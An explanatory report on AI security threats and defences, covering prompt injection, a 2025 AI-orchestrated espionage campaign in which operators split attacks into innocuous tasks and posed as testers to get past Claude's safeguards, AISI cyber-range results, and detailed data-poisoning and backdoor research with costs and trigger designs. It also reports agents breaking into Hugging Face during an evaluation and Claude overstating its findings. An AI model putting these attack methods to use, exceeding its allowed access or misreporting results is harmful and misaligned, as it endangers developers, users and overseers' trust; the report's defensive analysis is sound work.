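# Securing AI models and the systems that build and run them

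## What has to be protected, and how automation changes the threat

Securing an AI model means protecting the data, software, machines and files that go into it, and the services through which people use it, from theft, tampering and disruption. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, because a company that trains models, like other companies, has staff who open phishing emails, servers with unpatched flaws and suppliers with weak passwords. It also has things that few other companies do: training data gathered from strangers, clusters of thousands of specialised processors, and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

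Security engineers classify the harm an attacker can do by which of three properties the owner loses. Confidentiality means that only the people and programs the owner has authorised can read something. Integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can use it when they need it. An owner can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights breaks confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged and usable, so the owner may not notice.

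### One model, from collected data to working agent

Suppose a developer is building a model that writes software. It copies public code and text from the web, licenses some private code, and pays contractors to write examples of good answers. An attacker who breaks in at this stage can steal the licensed code and the contractors' work. But anyone can alter the data without breaking in, by publishing a web page or code repository that the developer's crawler will later collect. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the model might write sound login code except when a certain company's name appears in the file. Disruption at this stage is cruder and involves deleting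 the dataset or flooding its sources with junk.

The data then enter the pipeline, the chain of data processing, code, machines and release steps that produces the model. The developer wrote only a small part of it. The rest comes from the supply chain, meaning the datasets, software packages, pretrained models, tools and cloud services that the developer takes from others. A package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so a tampered package can read the credentials on the machine (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program use a system) and send them to an attacker. Attackers have compromised LiteLLM, for example, a package that programs use to call many providers' models.

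Training occupies the cluster for weeks or months. During that time the developer saves intermediate copies of the weights, which are worth stealing. So is the training code, which contains methods that competitors may lack. Someone with write access could change the training examples, or the scoring rule used to reward good answers, without leaving any visible sign in the resulting model. Stopping the run is also expensive. With 10,000 processors at an assumed two dollars an hour each, a three-day outage wastes 10,000 × 2 × 72, or $1.44 million, not counting the delay.

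When training ends, the weights are a file in storage. Copies soon go to the servers that answer requests, to backups and perhaps to outside testers' machines, and a thief could steal the weights from any of these places. The thief may be an intruder or an insider, meaning someone who misuses their legitimate access or whose access others misuse. An attacker who can write to the storage could also replace the model with an altered one, or encrypt it and demand a ransom.

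A developer releasing a model either publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access through an interface. Publishing the weights deliberately gives up confidentiality, but users then need integrity, some assurance that the file they downloaded is the one the developer made. Selling access keeps the weights private, but every customer can send inputs and collect outputs. A customer with enough outputs can attempt distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another and counts as adversarial when the provider has forbidden it. Outsiders can also try to extract fragments of training data from the answers or overload the service.

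Finally, a customer uses the model as an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, for example by running code, browsing or sending messages. The customer gives it a key to a code repository and asks it to handle bug reports. One of those reports contains a line telling the agent to post the repository's passwords to an outside address. This is prompt injection, text placed in material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Integrity fails first, because the agent is no longer following the customer's instructions, and the loss of confidentiality results from that. A different line could have made the agent delete the repository.

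### Where a model differs from ordinary software

Changing a conventional program's behaviour usually requires changing its code, and a reviewer can read the change before it goes in. The program can process data such as customer records without being changed by them, but a model's training data shapes its behaviour as code shapes a program's. The controls companies put around source code (who may change it, who reviews it, what record is kept) ought therefore to cover training data as well. This is difficult because no team can read billions of documents the way it reads a few hundred lines of new code.

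No one can inspect a finished model the way an analyst takes apart a suspicious program. The weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, and no known method turns them into a complete list of what the model will do. Testing helps only with the inputs that testers think of. If a backdoor's trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰ possibilities, about 141 trillion, and a laboratory that could test a million a second would need about four and a half years to try them all. A matching digital signature shows only that the file is the one the developer signed, and the developer may have signed a poisoned model without knowing it. Confidence in a model's integrity therefore has to rest largely on knowing which data, code and machines were used to produce it.

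The last difference is that someone who steals weights has the product, while someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build a factory. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. The thief avoids the whole cost of training but still has to pay for the processors needed to run the model. The loss is also permanent, because an owner can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen key but cannot recall a stolen file. The stolen copy also runs without the provider's account checks and filters.

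### Automation inside the developer's own walls

All of this would matter even if people wrote all code and carried out every attack by hand, but it is more pressing now that both coding and attacks are being automated.

Developers now let agents write and run code, including the code that trains the next model. An agent asked to repair a failing test may install and run a new package within seconds. A person might have checked who maintains the package first. That check was never a strong control, but it disappears unless the developer builds a replacement. Errors also spread further, because a bad package in the training code can affect every model that the pipeline produces afterwards.

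Agents hold credentials because they can do little without them. An agent that deploys software needs a key to the servers, and it will use whatever the key permits at machine speed, whether the instruction came from its owner, an attacker or its own misreading of the task. Agents can cause a breach without an outside attacker, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during an evaluation in July 2026. After incidents of this kind, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. The NCSC warned against relying on detection after the fact.

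### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have automated their work as well. The most detailed account of a real case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

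The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

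People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and decide what data to take. Anthropic reports that finding and exploiting one flaw took the model one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Overall, Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

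That percentage measures effort rather than judgement. People still chose the targets and made the riskiest decisions. They also did much of the checking, because Claude often overstated its findings, listing credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The tools were mostly standard open-source penetration-testing programs, so the novelty was the labour saved. The estimates are Anthropic's own, based only on its view of Claude accounts, and its published report contains no technical traces that other defenders could use to confirm them.

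Checks on single requests missed the campaign because no request looked like espionage on its own, and it went undetected until the sustained pattern of activity revealed it.

### What the AI Security Institute has measured

The models in that campaign are now more than a year old, and finding out whether their weaknesses persist requires measurement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has the longest public record of such measurements. Its early figures were simple success rates. On tasks suited to an apprentice, models succeeded less than 9 percent of the time in 2023 and around 50 percent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

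Success rates on a fixed set of tasks stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* instead used a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert and still be completed by a model with a given reliability. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on the tasks and worked out the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

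AISI fits an exponential curve, H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), to the results of the best models, where H is the horizon and d is its doubling time. It estimated d at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the data of METR, a non-profit that times models on software tasks. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the curve.

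The suite could not measure how far above, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to keep models comparable. Without the cap, success rates were too high to estimate a horizon. The figures therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from these models. In another respect they overstate the models' abilities, because the tasks are self-contained puzzles and cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

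To test longer operations, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models began with a foothold inside.

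AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers this range, and the details here come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems of accounts and permissions for its corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. The models started with network access but no account in the company's domains, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator. The test is unusually relevant to AI companies because a walled-off research network is roughly where they would keep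 their weights.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier ranges.

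Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security staff watched the network, and one of the Windows protections for stored credentials was off because it clashed with the simulation. A router had also been misconfigured by accident, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI nonetheless calls its result a floor, arguing that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner would improve it. That seems right about the models, but it does not carry over to the danger facing a network with people on watch. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was a good deal better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden, averaging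 52 percent on Irregular's evasion tests compared with Sol's 51.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks unaided. He expects models with published weights to reach comparable ability during 2027, since they trail the frontier by four to six months. A provider's safeguards and account bans cannot stop attackers who have downloaded such a model.

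### Whether attacks are in fact increasing

A test shows what attackers could do, not what they have done. The NCSC's annual counts are a better guide than most to actual attacks, because a public body with no product to sell compiles them. Each count covers the year to 31 August. The figures for 2025 are from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and those for 2026 are from ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

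| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |
| Change | +6% | −21% | −61% |

Reports rose slightly, but serious incidents fell steeply, to below even the 89 of the year to August 2024. The claim that threat volume is rising therefore looks weak, at least for serious attacks in the UK up to the summer of 2026. However, victims decide whether to report, and a change in how the NCSC grades incidents could account for part of the fall. Other official counts do not settle the question. NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter four cyber security insights 2025* reports only four significant incidents in the last quarter of 2025 and none in the agency's two most serious categories, a mix it treats as typical. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*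 reports that Richard Horne, the head of the UK's NCSC, spoke of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, about 75 percent of them with suspected links to states. That figure covers a different category and period, so it is not comparable with the 80.

The threat may have changed just after the annual count closed. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but gives no figure. Attackers are taking agent software made for penetration testing, running it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, and using it against whatever their targets expose to the internet. The attacks exploit old flaws with common tools, but they are faster, more persistent and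 cheaper than before. Horne's November warning of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, is a forecast.

An annual total of published vulnerabilities would not settle the question either, because a flaw enters the public catalogues only when somebody finds and reports it, possibly years after it was written. The NCSC's Project DROMOS used frontier models to examine government code and found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The search did not weaken the code, which improves whenever a genuine flaw is fixed. Counts of detected attacks have the same weakness. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations of suspected compromises, rose by 52 percent in a year, so alerts would increase even if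 the number of attacks stayed constant. Security vendors' reports count what their customers' systems detect, so a vendor that wins customers or improves its detector will report more attacks. It also has a commercial reason to emphasise the rise. Measuring a trend would require a fixed group of organisations and an unchanged method of detection, which few published figures have.

The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation matters more to a defender, but the evidence on it is thin. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported that the NCSC judged in 2025 that this interval had shrunk to days and that AI could cut it to hours. This was an expert judgement, not a measurement. A shorter interval would make weekly patching much less effective. If fixes appear evenly through the week and an organisation installs them every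 seventh day, attackers who need five days to exploit a flaw will do so before the fix is installed for 29 percent of the flaws they try, rising to 93 percent if they need only twelve hours. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised dealing with vulnerabilities within hours.

The evidence indicates that AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) notes that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks during its 2026 review year enabled a new class of attack. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began by one of four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services. An AI developer is exposed to all four, as well as to routes specific to AI development, which few incident statistics cover.

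### Threats by stage

| Stage | Theft (confidentiality) | Alteration (integrity) | Disruption (availability) | What automation adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Copying of licensed or private data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Deletion of datasets, floods of junk | Cheap production of plausible poisoned material |
| Taking in software and pretrained models | Theft of credentials by a malicious package | Tampered packages, tools or models | Loss of a package or service that the pipeline needs | Agents that install packages nobody has read |
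| Training | Copying of intermediate weights and training code | Changes to examples, code or scoring rules | Halted runs, hijacked processors | Agents with write access to training code, faster exploitation of unpatched machines |
| Storing weights | Copying by intruders or insiders | Substitution of an altered model | Deletion, or encryption for ransom | Repeated intrusion attempts at low cost |
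| Release | Distillation, extraction of training data | Counterfeit or altered downloads | Overload of the service | Scripted accounts that query around the clock |
| Use as an agent | Leaks of files and credentials through prompt injection | Hijacked instructions, unwanted changes to code or records | Deletion of files, services shut down in error | Harmful actions at machine speed under valid credentials |

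## Keeping poisoned data out of training

Data poisoning exploits how a language model learns. The model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and after every batch of documents the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. To create a backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which some unwanted behaviour always follows a trigger, and the model gradually learns to associate the two. If almost nobody else writes the trigger string, clean documents do little to weaken the association, however many there are. They even help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

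Developers train a model in stages, and poisoning each stage takes a different kind of access. Pretraining, the longest stage, uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has a chance of getting text into the data. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of sample requests and good answers, which the developer writes, buys or commissions. To poison that set, an attacker would have to become a contractor or corrupt one. Feedback data record which of two answers a person preferred. The developer trains a separate reward model to imitate those preferences, then trains the main model to earn high scores from it. A rater who favours harmful answers whenever a trigger appears can corrupt the reward model and, through it, the main one. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), researchers have used this route to plant triggers that make a model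 comply with harmful requests in general.

### Cheap ways into web data

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could do this and what it would cost.

One method exploits the way researchers share image datasets. Many datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute directly, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. If a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing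 only 1,000 images in their own copy and training an image model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60 percent of cases. The researchers also bought some lapsed domains, logged the visitors, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other method targets Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of the live site and publishes periodic copies for developers to use. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the copy stays in it for good. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article:

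t ≈ T + (t′ − T′)

Here T is the start of the new copy, T′ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is when the program reached the article in the previous copy. If the program reached an article five hours into the last copy, it will reach it about five hours into the next. Most predictions were accurate to within 30 minutes. Allowing for the time editors take to react, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious text in 6.5 percent of English articles, though they expected account blocks to keep the real figure lower. They made no edits, and they found no sign that anyone had used the domain method against the two datasets they checked.

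Wikipedia is only a small part of a language model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Victoria Graf and colleagues, reports that it makes up about 0.067 percent of the documents in one modern collection. Graf and colleagues studied the general web crawls that supply most of the rest, where an attacker can add text to pages that other people own. Much of that text never reaches a model because the crawler misses the page or a filter discards it. If one planted document in a thousand survived, an attacker who wanted 250 in the training set would have to plant 250,000.

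### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. On that view, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

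The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per weight, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

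The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, which read as gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours show up only after fine-tuning.

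The team measured perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. Anthropic's charts of the 500-document runs show final rises between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes, and the larger models did not have consistently smaller rises. The models learned the backdoor after reading similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the largest had by then read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

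The poisoned share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

- Training tokens: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion
- Poisoned tokens: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent, or about one token in 619,000

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the largest training set, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of this length.

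Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The same held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and fitted a curve to the results:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

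S is the attack's success rate, n the size of the fine-tuning set and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 percent, the curve gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs about four more for a hundred times as much data. The team points out that other formulas might fit as well, so the curve summarizes these runs but is a poor basis for predicting much larger ones.

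### What 2026 research adds

The gibberish backdoor would be a nuisance in a real product, but it does not steal data or run commands. The largest model tested was also far smaller than current leading models, and Souly and colleagues did not show that the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

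Later experiments suggest that harder behaviours take more poisoned examples to plant. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it also shows that 250 are not always enough.

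Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the most worrying extension in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it when the trigger appeared. An attacker can rewrite such a script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control.

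One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own machine would supply. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

| Model size (weights) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
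|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as a success when any one of them works makes the attack look more reliable than it is. An agent with an 8 percent chance of misbehaving on each attempt would score 1 − 0.92³², or 93 percent. An 8 percent chance may still be enough for an attacker, since a deployed agent meets the same trigger many times.

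The attack also used many poisoned documents, about 500,000. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts. Hu and colleagues kept the training data at 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. The rise with model size is worrying, but the evidence for it comes from three small models.

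*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines general damage instead of backdoors. It compares poisoned models with matching clean ones and finds that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data. In a smooth theoretical model, a would be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. These findings are consistent with the 250-document result, because a backdoor can work without affecting clean text. The relationship matters more to the protesters described in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, who want to make models worse in general by flooding the web with misleading material. If the damage depends on the share, they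 have to produce more of it as training sets grow.

### Recording sources and fixing hashes

Before training, developers can start defending against poisoned data by recording where each document came from, when they collected it, and who wrote it, if known. If a site turns out to be hostile, they can use these records to find its documents and every model trained on them. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions official guidance from 2025 that treats data as part of the supply chain. But a record of origin does not show whether the contents are trustworthy. For example, a stranger's comment on a reputable news site is recorded under the site's address. The records are cheap to store. At 500 bytes per document, records for 10 billion documents take up 5 terabytes. The greater burdens are keeping the records attached while programs split, merge and rewrite the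 documents, and giving up useful text of unknown origin.

Hashes let users detect changes made after a dataset was collected. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. If a dataset's maker publishes a hash for every image, users can discard any download that no longer matches. This prevents attackers from poisoning the dataset by buying lapsed domains, and it catches substituted files designed to attack the machine that processes them. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have since published hashes.

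Strict hash checking can throw away a lot of good data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues returned to a list of 3.3 million images that they had first downloaded in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. Checking would have discarded 62 percent of the available images, including any that had only been resized or re-encoded, since either change alters the hash. Looser fingerprints tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft an image to fool them. A developer that stores its own copy keeps the images but has to pay for storage and accept the legal risk.

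A hash also can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the hash was computed. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each copy for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors undo from 50 to 90 percent. This method doesn't carry over to general web crawls, which have no trusted editors and no trusted first version to compare against.

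### Filtering and limiting each source

Filters examine the text itself and remove duplicates, known malicious strings and text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. They would probably have caught the gibberish documents of the 2025 experiment. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine server repair that mentioned the trigger and the command. With a model of 4 billion weights and the file-path trigger, this prose gave the 92.7 percent in the table, compared with 3.2 percent for imitation conversations. Prose is also harder to filter, because it has no unusual format to search for.

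The more documents an attacker plants, the larger the share a filter must catch. To leave no more than 250 in the training data, it must catch 97.5 percent of 10,000 planted documents, or 99.75 percent of 100,000. If the filter also wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents, then in a collection of a billion with 10,000 planted, it would discard about 10 million good documents to remove at most 10,000 poisoned ones. No team could review that many flagged documents by hand. Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data. Developers have this advantage only if they keep the data and continue to inspect it with newer filters.

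Developers can also contain an attacker by limiting how much any one source contributes. Given the 250-document result, the limit should be a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage, because even 0.001 percent of a billion documents is 10,000. Developers also need to limit document length, since an attacker guaranteed one page in the training data could make that page longer, as Anthropic points out. These limits work against someone who controls a single site, but they do little against someone who can spread documents across many sites. With a limit of 25 documents per site, an attacker needs ten sites to place 250 documents, which would cost $120 at an assumed $12 per domain. The limits also exclude good material from large sites such as Wikipedia and code repositories. If developers exempt those sites, they need a separate limit for each account, because strangers can write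 there.

Limits make more sense for contractors, whom the developer can identify. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80 percent of the time. If no contractor could supply more than 20 examples, three to five would have to collude to supply that many. A set of 100,000 examples would then need 5,000 contractors, which is a good reason to reserve such a strict limit for the most sensitive data.

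### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Some methods reconstruct the trigger by altering an input step by step until the model misbehaves. Others train a classifier to distinguish the internal patterns of backdoored models from those of clean ones. Both require computing time and access to the weights, and the classifier must be trained on a collection of known backdoored models.

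These methods do best against careless attackers. In the *SilentCall* experiments, a model that had seen more poisoned than harmless examples was easy to catch without knowing the trigger, because its behaviour no longer depended on the trigger. The published evidence is also limited. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested backdoor defences on models whose training data was at most 5 percent poisoned. That range is realistic for an outsider who slips documents into a web crawl, but someone who builds a malicious model and gives it away can poison as much of the data as they like.

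Even a careful test that finds no problems does not prove that a model has no backdoor. If a model behaves well on 100,000 randomly chosen prompts, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of that kind. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately, and random prompts will almost never contain a trigger as rare as the ten-letter string described earlier.

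Testers also cannot rely on similar triggers to lead them to the real one. Souly and colleagues examined a Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but behaved correctly on all requests without it and on 93 percent of requests with a similar-looking trigger. Even a tester who guesses the right trigger might not see the backdoor fire. A backdoor that fires on 0.35 percent of attempts has about a 10.5 percent chance of firing at least once in 32 attempts, as in the table, but ten attempts would reveal nothing 97 percent of the time.

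Ability tests don't reveal poisoning. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's commands before they run is the more practical defence, because a command can do harm only if it runs, whatever triggered it.

### Training the backdoor out

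The remaining option is to train the model further on clean data, which may weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on their language-switching backdoor. About 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, cut the attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent. On Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. But the team knew which behaviour to correct. Ordinary clean pretraining, which did not target that behaviour, weakened the backdoor only slowly.

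Hu and colleagues found no such effect. Their agents went through three rounds of clean training, first on sample answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with checkable results. For the 4-billion-weight model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 percent of prompts after rounds one, two and three. The first round brought the backdoor out, because the raw model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that their prose documents teach the model a supposed fact that training in tool use never contradicts. If so, earlier successes against poison made of sample conversations may be weak evidence about poison written as prose.

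Further training on a few thousand examples costs little, so it is worth doing even though the benefits are uncertain. Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison introduced in pretraining may require retraining the model from scratch. For a model trained on 10,000 processors for 90 days (2,160 hours), at $2 per processor per hour, that would cost $43.2 million. Restarting from an intermediate copy would cost less, but only if the developer's records show that the poisoned documents entered late in training.

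## Controlling the software packages and pretrained models that enter the pipeline

A malicious software package can do harm within seconds of being installed, whereas a poisoned document affects only the models that train on it. The package can steal credentials, change training data, or replace the weights of a finished model. A pretrained model from a public site can contain the same kind of malicious code, as well as a backdoor in its weights.

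### How a package reaches a machine and runs

Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can register a project. When a programmer asks for a package, a program called an installer picks the newest version that the programmer's settings allow. It also fetches the package's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, and their dependencies in turn. Installing one tool for building agents may therefore bring in a dozen packages the programmer has never heard of.

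Some packages arrive as source code, and the installer runs their build scripts, so an attacker's code can run during installation. Others arrive ready-made, and the installer only unpacks them. Their code normally runs later, when a program imports the package. But Python also runs code from startup files, which programmers use to adjust its settings. Each time Python starts, it executes any line beginning with "import" in the .pth files in the folder that holds installed packages. It also loads a file named sitecustomize.py if it finds one. A malicious package can add its own startup file, and every Python program in that environment will then run the attacker's code, even if the program never uses the package.

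### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM converts requests for more than 100 language models into one format. Many companies run it as a gateway that holds their keys to all the providers, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36 percent of the cloud environments in its data (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026).

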